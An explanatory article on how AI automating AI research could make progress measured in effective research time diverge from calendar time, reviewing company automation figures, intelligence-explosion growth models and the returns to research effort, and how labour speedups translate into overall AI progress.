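# Calendar time and effective research time when AI automates AI research

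## What is effective research time, and how does it differ from calendar time?

Effective research time measures how much research has gone into artificial intelligence. Its unit is the amount of work a specified organisation does in a year without AI help. Calendar time is ordinary time, which engineers also call wall-clock time. For most of the field's history the distinction mattered little, because people did the research and the amount of it grew only as fast as laboratories could hire people and buy chips. AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and, to a smaller extent, decide what to try next. If the models speed up research, more of it gets done in a calendar year than before. AI progress plotted against the date then has a different shape from the same progress plotted against effective research time.

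### What AI research consists of

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, define AI research and development (AI R&D) as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. They divide it by job. Research scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments, puzzle over unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, watch that it does not crash, fix bugs, and build the datasets and simulated environments in which models train. The ideas that survive go into a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. A large one can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence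 explosion?*

All this uses researchers' labour, data and compute (computing hardware and time on it). A company needs chips at the same time to run experiments, to train the final model and now also to run the AI systems that help with the research. The steps also depend on each other, so a problem at any step can delay the whole process. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post on the company's own use of AI, describes a process in which a new idea needs an evaluation to judge it, infrastructure to test it at scale and someone to catch the bugs before it can improve a core model.

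AI progress can come from hardware or software. Software progress means improvement from better algorithms, data and training methods on a fixed amount of hardware. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because researchers can use a better model in their work almost at once, while better chips require manufacturing and construction that often take years. Effective compute combines both sources of progress by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gains from software. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software alone doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. At that rate, a company that bought no new chips for nine months would still end up with four times the effective compute.

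### How much of the work AI does in late 2026

AI R&D automation means AI systems doing the coding, experiments and idea-finding that produce better AI systems. Toner and colleagues apply the term to any use of AI that speeds up AI R&D, up to full automation. The leading companies are now somewhere in the middle of that range, and two of them have published figures.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude "leads" when it does most of the work while people give high-level instructions and supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of the work that Anthropic measured, according to 杨 in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic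 26% AI研发工作*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

OpenAI announced in its September post that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers hand these tasks to agents, which are AI models that work on their own using tools such as a code editor. In mid-August, the research organisation's agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the humans' total working time.

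OpenAI published a second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main numbers. In October, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. In August, OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents produced.

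These figures do not measure how much faster research is going. If Claude had taken over 26% of a fixed amount of work, and staff had spent all the time they saved on the rest, the work would take 74% as long and research would run about 1.35 times as fast. But the true gain is smaller if Claude's share includes jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, and larger if Claude also speeds up the work it does not lead. Agent-workdays are just as hard to convert into a speedup, because an agent can finish a morning's work in ten minutes or spend all night on a dead end. OpenAI warns that overall progress will probably not keep up with metrics of this kind.

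### The two clocks side by side

A small example shows what a real speed would do. Take as the reference a laboratory as it stood in 2024, with that year's staff and chips and no AI help. Suppose that by 2028 the same laboratory, thanks to AI, gets through research three times as fast, experiments included. Between January and December 2028 it does the work for which the 2024 laboratory would have needed three years. One calendar year has held three effective research years. (The speed need not be constant. Six months at double speed and six at quadruple speed also add up to three.)

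Suppose the laboratory's models steadily gain ten points on some capability test per effective research year. Their scores form a straight line when plotted against effective research time, but when plotted against calendar time they rise by ten points a year at the old speed and by thirty in 2028. If an outside auditor always needs six months to examine a model, the laboratory's scores rise by five points during an audit in 2024 and by fifteen during one in 2028.

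### Work done and progress made

Effective research time measures the work that people and machines put in. Equivalent years of progress measure output, as the time the same gain would have taken at a specified earlier pace. In the example, the two are equal because thirty points is three years' progress at ten points a year.

Effective research years and equivalent years of progress differ when ideas get harder to find. If the reference laboratory needs one year of work to gain the first ten points and two years to gain the next ten, three effective research years produce twenty points, which is only two equivalent years of progress. This pattern is usual in other fields. Chan and colleagues note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed substantially more research labour to keep up the same rate of progress. A lucky discovery can temporarily make a year's work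 yield more than a year's progress.

Discussions of AI often conflate the amount of research work done with the progress it produces. Chan and colleagues are measuring progress when they describe a scenario in which a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. OpenAI's November post lists lines of code changed and research experiments under "outputs", next to an index of model capabilities. Only the capability index measures progress. Staff do produce code and experiments, but these count here as work done, because a laboratory could double its experiments and learn very little more from them.

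The choice of definition matters most for the common claim that AI progress is smooth in research time. If research time means equivalent years of progress, the claim is true by definition. One year of research time is then the amount of progress that used to take a year, so progress plotted against research time is always a straight line. A sudden breakthrough would count as many years passing at once. The claim can be tested only if research time measures input, because progress per unit of work could then be steady, falling or jumpy.

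An input clock can still be circular, because somebody has to convert the work of AI agents into years of the reference organisation's work, and the easiest method is to look at how much faster the models are improving. AP (2026), for instance, citing METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anyone who infers from this that research effort has doubled will find that progress per unit of effort has held steady, but only because they assumed it. To avoid this, the conversion has to start from the work itself, for example by timing how long people without AI need for the same tasks.

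Two multipliers express the difference AI makes at a given moment. The labour multiplier is how many times more research work the staff get done with AI help than without it. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI help. One researcher at the Georgetown workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken the researcher hours. The labour multiplier would be lower than that speedup, because it averages over the whole job, including tasks nobody would choose to give a model. The progress multiplier is usually much smaller still, because faster staff have no more chips than before and still have to wait for experiments to finish. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that staff working about five times as fast would double overall progress.

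### Why the reference has to be stated

A figure such as "three effective research years" is only meaningful relative to a baseline, meaning the staff and compute whose yearly progress counts as one year. Labs were adding researchers and chips long before AI was useful to them. A hypothetical lab that grew from 200 researchers in 2021 to 800 in 2025, with compute growing in proportion, could have completed up to four effective research years in 2025, measured against its 2021 self, with no help from AI. A claim that research now runs four times as fast might therefore reflect only growth in staff and compute. The same problem appears in company data. OpenAI found that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 and that the rise coincided with heavier use of its coding agent, but it added that its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025.

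There are two sensible ways to choose the reference organisation. One is to freeze an organisation at a date, such as the 2024 laboratory, which suits a chart covering many years. The other is to compare today's organisation with the same organisation without AI, keeping this year's staff and chips. This isolates AI's contribution, and both multipliers use it. Measured against a frozen organisation, progress per effective research year was falling all along if capabilities rose steadily by the calendar while staff and compute multiplied. In that case, capabilities kept rising steadily only because companies kept adding staff and compute.

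Output also needs a reference pace. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem in steps before they answer). Models without reasoning have gained 6 points a year. A gain of 42 points is three equivalent years of progress at the first rate and seven at the second. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years it covers as over the two before. Measured at the earlier pace, each of the later calendar years would count as nearly two years of progress. Most of that progress came from a period when AI led hardly any of the research.

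The measure of progress is also a choice. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how a single measure of software quality should weigh efficiency (the same performance for less compute) against new capabilities (tasks no earlier system could do), so two careful people can disagree about how many years ahead the same model is.

### What depends on the gap

Experts disagree about how far effective research time will diverge from calendar time. At the Georgetown workshop, participants with strong views fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress towards a high degree of automation, while the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the disagreement, because each camp interprets the data using its own assumptions about how research works.

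If calendar time and effective research time do diverge, past trends become harder to interpret. A forecaster who extends a trend over calendar time assumes that research will keep speeding up only as it did before, while one who extends a trend over research effort assumes that each unit of effort will keep producing progress as it did before. The two forecasts nearly agree while research speed changes slowly, so a good track record for either is weak evidence about which will hold when AI does most of the research.

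Toner and colleagues warn that faster progress would leave researchers, executives, policymakers and the public less time to notice a dangerous capability, understand it and intervene. Much of what they would need to do takes a minimum amount of calendar time. Anthropic observed, in a paper described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, that even an AI that improves itself cannot bring an election forward or find out early what a drug does over decades of use. Chan and colleagues think defences could speed up along with threats in computer security, where both are largely digital. But a vaccine would still have to be manufactured and given to people one at a time, however quickly an AI designed it.

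## How can steady progress per unit of research become abrupt on the calendar?

The idea that progress can be steady per unit of research but abrupt on the calendar is about forty years old, and it began with hardware. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves about every four years because computer scientists keep working on it, then imagined machines that could do the same work. Once there were as many artificial researchers as human ones, the amount of research would double and the cost would halve in two years. Cheaper computing would make it possible to run more artificial researchers, who would make computing cheaper still.

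In the model, money buys artificial researchers at the going price of computing, and that price falls at a percentage rate proportional to the total number of researchers. Halving the price always takes the same amount of research, equal to four years of work by a community of the original size, so a year of one researcher's work never becomes more productive. Progress speeds up on the calendar only because more researchers are working each year.

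In Solomonoff's model, the research community becomes infinitely large at a definite date, and a smaller budget only postpones that date. If each year's budget would buy, at starting prices, machines equal to the whole human research community, the date is 4.62 years away. With a tenth of that budget it is 11.11 years away, and with a hundredth it is 21.51 years away. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that date, but he still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11.11-year case.

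### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a post to a futurist mailing list, gave a short version of the argument. Computer power doubles every two years. If the researchers are programs running on the computers, it doubles every two subjective years, or years as the researchers experience them. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so their next two subjective years of work take one calendar year, the two after that take six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so computer power becomes infinite after four calendar years. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a "speed explosion" and credits the argument to Solomonoff, though the halving series is Yudkowsky's.

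In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computing speed by a fixed factor. If people alone add knowledge at a steady rate, computing speed grows exponentially, as it had for decades. If computers alone add it, at a rate proportional to their speed, computing speed goes to infinity at a definite date.

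Moravec thought the most realistic model was one in which people and computers both contribute knowledge. Its unit of time is how long people alone would need to make computers about 2.7 times faster. Five units before the critical date, computers add less than 1% as much knowledge as people do. One unit before it, they add 58% as much, and a tenth of a unit before it, more than nine times as much. For nearly all of that history, someone measuring computing speed would have seen ordinary exponential growth.

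In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky pointed out that the historical record fits "exponential in calendar time" and "exponential in researchers' time" equally well, because human brains have always run at the same speed. He preferred to measure progress in researchers' time because research causes the improvement.

The essay also distinguishes engineers who use computers from engineers who run on them. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers received chips from ten years in the future, the next doubling might take seventeen months instead of eighteen, because computing power was not what held them back. A commenter objected that chip design depends heavily on simulation. If the engineers were software, chips six doublings ahead would make everything they did 64 times as fast. Only part of the research workforce at today's AI laboratories runs on chips.

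Faster researchers would still hit stalls, but the stalls would take less calendar time. Yudkowsky considered a ten-year gap in which chips did not improve. Researchers running a hundred times as fast as people would get through it in about five weeks.

### Ideas that get harder to find

In the 1996 exchange, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the argument left out the difficulty of getting smarter, which might increase so fast that smarter beings would take longer over each step. *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (Hanson 1998) added that, over the previous half-century, the doubling time of computer hardware had not changed in proportion to the number of people working on it. Yudkowsky (1998) replied the same day that the halving series illustrated positive feedback and did not describe a plausible situation, partly because nothing justified an endless run of equal doublings.

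Hanson's objection calls for a number that measures how fast research gets harder. Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation that has one. They write it as a single equation, but splitting it in two keeps the research clock and the calendar apart. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the effective research time so far, in years of the reference organisation's work. Leaving out constants, the first equation is

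dA/dR = A^(1−β)

The left side is the gain in quality from a little more research. The number β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, each unit of research raises quality by the same percentage. If β is 1, each unit adds the same amount, which is a shrinking percentage. If β is above 1, the amount added also shrinks. For any β above 0, A grows smoothly, as R^(1/β).

Each doubling of quality takes 2^β times as much research as the one before it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up, such as removing duplicate text from training data scraped off the web.

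The second equation gives the speed at which research accumulates:

dR/dt = E^λ

Here t is calendar time and E is research labour as a multiple of the reference organisation's. The number λ (lambda) determines how much more research a larger workforce does. Doubling the labour doubles the research if λ = 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for one another.

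So far E could be anything. Chan and colleagues assume that AI does all the research and that E is proportional to A. If better software means models that cost half as much to run, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. If it means more capable models, the assumption is less certain, because it depends on how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth. Chan and colleagues use a simple proportion, which they call potentially questionable.

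With E proportional to A, and A growing as R^(1/β), the second equation becomes

dR/dt ∝ R^r, where r = λ/β

This r is the returns to research effort. Each doubling of quality makes the next one take 2^β times as much research, but it also lets the laboratory's workforce do 2^λ times as much research per month. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r equals 1, the two effects cancel and the doublings come at regular intervals, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the same result in percentages, with each 1% added to cumulative research raising the growth rate by r − 1 percent.

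Yudkowsky's halving series is the case β = 0 and λ = 1. Each doubling takes the same amount of research, but the workforce does it twice as fast each time, so the calendar time halves. Hanson in effect objects that β is well above 0.

Research can still speed up when r is below 1. At r = ½, effective research time grows as the square of calendar time, so each calendar year holds more research than the year before, even though the percentage growth of quality falls. On a chart with linear axes, the curve can therefore bend upwards while its doublings get slower.

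Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses r differently, for 1 + λ − β, which is the exponent of A when the two equations are combined into one for dA/dt. Ord's r and λ/β both equal 1 when λ equals β, but they generally differ.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

For this model, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three subfields of AI research and make r about 1.39. Each doubling then needs 2.01 times as much research as the last, but the workforce does research 2.64 times as fast, so the doubling takes 76% as long (2.01 ÷ 2.64). They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, the recent doubling time of training efficiency.

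| Doubling of software quality | Research it needs (first doubling = 1) | Months it takes | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 4.1 | 2.6 | 10.5 |
| 5th | 16 | 1.5 | 14.0 |
| 7th | 67 | 0.9 | 16.0 |
| 9th | 271 | 0.5 | 17.2 |

The percentage growth of software quality per month rises by 31% with each doubling, so it reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings, which take about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

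Quality plotted against research time is almost a straight line, because β is so close to 1, and no breakthrough occurs at any point. Plotted against the calendar on ordinary axes, the same points stay near the bottom of the chart for most of a year and then rise steeply. The ninth doubling takes fifteen days and supplies half of the total rise in quality. Those fifteen days also contain half of all the research done since the start, so progress per unit of research is as steady then as it was in the first month. A six-month audit begun in month 11 would end more than five doublings later.

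The model cannot be right for long after that. Infinitely many doublings would take only about 19 months in total, so software quality would become infinite less than two months after the ninth. Chan and colleagues do not believe this, noting that researchers must solve some problems in sequence, that hardware has a top speed, and that r must eventually drop below 1 as progress approaches physical and computational limits. Ord adds that software quality could become infinite by a finite date only if the time for one round of AI improvement shrank towards zero.

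Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, compares such infinities to those in theories of gravity, which show where a theory stops applying without discrediting it elsewhere. The comparison seems fair, but it doesn't establish where the growth model stops applying. If r fell below 1 after three doublings, the pace would have a little more than doubled. If r fell below 1 only after nine doublings, software quality would have risen 512-fold by then.

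Growth can also accelerate rapidly without reaching infinity at a finite date. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that when the growth of x is proportional to x raised to any power above 1, x reaches infinity at a finite date, which moves later as the power approaches 1. But when x grows in proportion to x(1 + log x), it eventually overtakes every exponential yet remains finite at every date. Ord shows that there is a whole family of such equations, which models built on powers of A leave out. Nobody has shown that AI research follows a power law closely enough for these other forms to be ignored.

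### How well anyone knows r

There is no fully automated laboratory to observe, so researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the research workforce grew to keep it improving. Suppose software quality doubled at regular intervals while the workforce grew by 65% per doubling, which corresponds to an r of 1.39. Under full automation, each doubling of quality would also double the workforce. That is more than the 65% that steady progress requires, so progress would accelerate. If steady progress had required the workforce to double each time, r would be 1.

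Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, made this comparison using evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science. For image recognition, they cite OpenAI's finding that the computing power needed to run an algorithm at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, meaning efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They concluded that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows, which puts r above 1.

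Chan and colleagues use estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025). The central values for r in the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The ranges with a 90% chance of containing the true value, given the model and the data, are much wider. They run from about 0.73 to 2.09 in one subfield, 0.38 to 2.71 in another and 1.07 to 3.21 in the third, so two of the three include values below 1.

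Differences of this size in r greatly change the calendar time. If β stays at 1.01, the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, and only r varies, nine doublings take less than six months when r is 3.21 and about 17 months at the central estimate. They take 40 months when r is exactly 1, about eight years when it is 0.73, and more than 33 years when it is 0.38.

Even a precise r would not fix the timetable, because r is the ratio of λ to β, and the length of each doubling depends on their difference. The value of 1.40 for λ is also surprising. It implies that doubling the workforce multiplies research output by more than two and a half, whereas Ord describes the standard theory as holding λ at 1 or below because researchers get in each other's way. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, β would be 0.72 and the tenfold pace would arrive after about 23 months. Solomonoff gave a reason why λ might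 exceed 1 for machines. The parts of one large machine can share everything they know, while human scientists have to communicate through speech, which conveys much less.

Chan and colleagues list several ways the estimates could be wrong, including one that would make them too high. Researchers made their software improvements in years when compute was growing fast, and some of those improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains at high training compute than at low. Part of the apparent return to research may therefore come from added compute, and r would be lower in a laboratory whose stock of chips had stopped growing. A summary posted under the Ho and Whitfill article on the EA Forum gives a related estimate, which uses a laboratory's own inputs and treats compute as a separate bottleneck. This cuts the returns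 to about a third, which puts them below 1.

Other errors would make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training and improvements in the software that lets models use tools. They also treat a more capable model as equivalent to a larger number of average researchers. If a field needs one exceptional researcher, adding average ones may never be enough, and greater capability would then be worth more than the estimates reflect.

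Some errors could make estimates of r either too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measure the workforce by counting people who have published in a field. A narrow definition of the field misses outsiders who contributed ideas, and a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. This distorts r only if the miscounted group grew at a different rate from the rest, which could easily have happened in a field as fashionable as AI. Existing estimates also use training efficiency, although the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on the cost of running models, and nobody knows whether the returns are similar for both.

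Finally, the power law might not hold at all. Economists have checked the model against technologies that grew by a few percent a year, but growth in an intelligence explosion would be many times faster. Under Rescher's law, which Sandberg mentions, the number of first-rate findings in a science grows only with the logarithm of total investment. If software quality behaved the same way, every doubling of cumulative research would add the same amount, and no value of λ could keep the feedback accelerating.

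The central estimates favour acceleration, and they come from the only kind of data available. But they describe the progress human researchers made while compute was growing rapidly, and the question is about automated researchers working with a fixed stock of chips.

### Before automation is complete

The derivation assumed that AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, a model that is 1% better adds less than 1% to the total research effort, so the condition for acceleration is stricter. If it adds 0.5%, r has to exceed 2.

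Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues work out this more general condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) and apply it to Anthropic. In their model, AI progress at Anthropic would sustain its own acceleration if moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8 made the company's research 15% more productive. That threshold is demanding because Opus 4.8 scores only one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, gains of 15% per point would multiply research productivity about sevenfold in a year. From the last two years of progress, they roughly estimate that the actual gain is below the threshold. Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not yet reached it but think the newest systems are probably getting close.

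### Jumps, faster research and accelerating research

People who disagree about whether AI progress will be "sudden" often mean different things by the word. A jump is a large gain from very little research, as when one experiment leads to a method worth a year of ordinary work. It appears as a step whether progress is plotted against research time or calendar time.

A one-off rise in research speed doesn't change the research curve, but the calendar curve becomes steeper on the date of the rise and keeps its new slope. Eth and Davidson expect something like this as soon as AI can do all of AI R&D, because a company could then run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per day and that a model needs roughly 500,000 tokens to do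 a day of research work. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the figure could be about ten times too high or too low. How much faster research would go depends largely on whether the automated researchers had enough compute for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer that question using records from four AI companies, but two versions of their model gave divergent results.

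As long as r stays above 1, progress keeps accelerating on the calendar. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and the calendar curve never settles into a constant slope, though the research curve still has no break. Eth and Davidson stress that their case for a software intelligence explosion does not rely on a discontinuous jump, only on ordinary software improvements feeding back into the research that produces them.

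Over a short period, a one-off rise in the pace of research can matter more than continuing acceleration. A laboratory whose pace tripled overnight and then stayed constant would complete nine doublings in 13.5 months, sooner than the accelerating laboratory in the worked example. That example starts from today's doubling time of 4.5 months, so it leaves out any immediate gain from automation. If full automation tripled the pace on the first day and r were also 1.39, each doubling would take a third as long as in the example, and all nine would take less than six months.

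## How much does faster research labour speed up AI progress?

On common assumptions, a laboratory whose staff get ten times as much done will improve its models about twice as fast, rather than ten times as fast. Most of the difference arises because researchers need computing hardware however quickly they think, and the gain shrinks further as ideas get harder to find. The tenfold increase in output is also hard to reach, because AI has to speed up nearly everything researchers do.

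### The work that stays slow

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If a share p of the work goes s times as fast, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose AI makes 90% of a researcher's work 100 times faster, while the other 10% (meetings, say, or deciding which result to believe) takes as long as before. A job of 100 hours then takes 10.9 hours, which is a speedup of about 9. Even infinitely fast AI would only raise that to 10.

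The speedup therefore depends most on the last tasks to be automated. With AI still 100 times faster, automating 95% of the work gives a speedup of 17, and automating 99% gives 50. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, each 1% improvement in the technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage, so the limit on the speedup keeps rising as the technology improves.

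Amdahl's law applies to a fixed mix of tasks, but in practice researchers do more of whatever has become faster. If a researcher spends half the week writing code and coding becomes ten times faster, the same work takes 0.55 weeks, a speedup of 1.8. If the researcher still spends half the week on code, they produce ten times as much of it, and the week's work would previously have taken 5.5 weeks. The true gain is between 1.8 and 5.5, depending on how useful the extra code is.

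This makes company figures hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors add eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's *Notes* reports that Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued from this figure that Anthropic's researchers were plausibly getting more than twice as much done. METR (2026) also lists reasons why the amount of code might overstate the gain. AI might use more than twice as much code as a person to do the same thing. Staff might be producing a lot of low-stakes code that is worth 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code, or they might be coding with AI because it is fun and producing code that does nothing for research.

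### From labour to overall progress

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 R&D compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that the running time of experiments was the main limit on how far abundant AI labour could speed up progress. One said there was already a backlog of experiments. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) argues similarly that Manhattan Project physicists at Los Alamos who thought twice as fast would not have halved the time to an atomic bomb, because they would still have had to wait for the factories that made the uranium and plutonium.

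A simple way to combine the two inputs is the Cobb–Douglas function, which economists also use for factories and whole economies:

research speed = labour^a × compute^(1−a)

The exponent a measures how much labour matters relative to compute. Ten times the labour with ten times the compute makes research ten times as fast, whatever a is. If labour and compute matter equally, a is ½, and ten times the labour with the same compute makes software progress √10 times as fast, or about 3.2 times.

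A square root is a much weaker effect than the exponent of 1.40 (λ) in Chan and colleagues' growth model. Some of the progress attributed to labour in that model probably came from added chips.

The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of software efficiency and training compute, so speeding up software alone speeds up overall progress by less. If each supplied half of the old growth and only software speeds up, by a factor of 3.2, overall progress is ½ × 3.2 + ½ × 1, or about 2.1, times as fast as before.

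Half is a reasonable guess for software's share of overall progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, while software has improved efficiency by a factor of 3 to 10 a year. Software's share would then be between about 40% and 60%, and ten times the labour would make overall progress 1.9 to 2.3 times as fast.

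The exponent on labour matters much more, and nobody has measured it well. This is how many times more work the staff would have to get done for overall progress to double:

| Exponent on labour (a) | If software supplies half of progress | If software supplies two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 6.3 |
| 0.7 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made an estimate of this kind in April 2026, after Anthropic reported that its staff felt about four times as productive with its newest model. Greenblatt set the exponent *a* at 0.55 and software's share of overall progress at two thirds. Staff working four times as fast would then make software progress about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt also considered exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give an overall figure between 1.3 and 2.1.

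Anthropic's conversion was far more pessimistic. It estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, which implies staff working about 40 times as fast. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this estimate, and with an exponent of 0.55, a fortyfold speed-up would make progress more than five times as fast. But the table gives almost exactly 40 for an exponent of 0.3 and a software share of half, so Anthropic may simply think that labour matters less. Kwa, at METR, guesses that R&D would go twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. This is close to Greenblatt's estimate. Raising 3.5 to the power 0.55 gives almost exactly 2, so the two agree if Kwa's "R&D" means software research alone.

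### A fixed multiplier wears off

All these figures describe the speed on the day the extra labour arrives. A faster laboratory also uses up its easy ideas faster.

Suppose that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes in its calibration, and that each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. If AI then multiplies the staff's work by ten overnight and the multiplier stays there, software progress starts at 3.2 times the old pace, then slows to 1.7 times after six months and 1.3 times after a year. Eventually it returns to the old pace, with the laboratory about one year ahead of where it would have been. Progress stays faster than before only if the labour multiplier keeps rising.

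### Working backwards from doubled progress

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backwards from a speedup in AI progress. Cotra's colleagues at METR had just found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Cotra calculated how much faster Anthropic's staff would have to work to produce that doubling.

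If only software sped up, software progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widened this range to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's contribution to it are uncertain. If labour and experiments are equally important, the labour multiplier is the square of the software speedup, or between 4 and 9. Cotra then raised the estimate to about 10 because months of faster progress had already used up some of the easy ideas. That increase looks modest, since on the assumptions of the example above, three months at the faster pace would raise the range from 4–9 to 7–27.

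Cotra imagines Anthropic's researchers in a time-warp bubble where they live through ten days for every day outside, while their chips stay outside. Effective research time counts experiments as well as labour, so it passes more slowly than the researchers' own time. If progress speeds up by the square root of the labour speedup, as Cotra assumes, about three days of effective research time pass for each day outside.

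Cotra used the conversion to get the figure of ten, so that figure is not independent evidence for the conversion. The only independent check is that Anthropic staff informally report getting about 12 times as much done with the company's internal models. This check is weak, because when the staff's figure was 4 in April, Greenblatt's best guess at the true speedup was about 1.55, which would have made overall progress less than 20% faster.

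### Faster researchers and more researchers

A labour multiplier of ten could mean that everyone works ten times as fast or that there are ten times as many people working. Greenblatt calls the first serial labour acceleration and the second parallel labour acceleration, and defines both by what a company would accept in exchange for losing its AI. The AI gives a fourfold serial acceleration if the company would be just as happy to have all its employees work four times as fast, and a fourfold parallel acceleration if it would be just as happy to have four times as many employees of the same quality.

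Making researchers faster speeds up progress more than adding researchers. A researcher who works ten times as fast can do the tasks of ten people one after another, but a team of ten cannot always keep up with that researcher, because many steps depend on the result of the step before. If a project has twelve such steps, each needing a week of thought, the fast researcher finishes the thinking in six working days, while the team still needs twelve weeks. The team could work on ten projects at once, but that only helps if there are ten projects worth doing. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research as much by hiring any number of people.

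AI can supply both kinds of labour, but most models of automated research rely on a huge number of AI researchers working at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that these models wrongly assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

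Trammell proposes that there is a limit to how much research effort a field can use at any moment. The limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is an example. Beyond the limit, extra researchers add nothing until someone improves those tools, which is itself a research problem.

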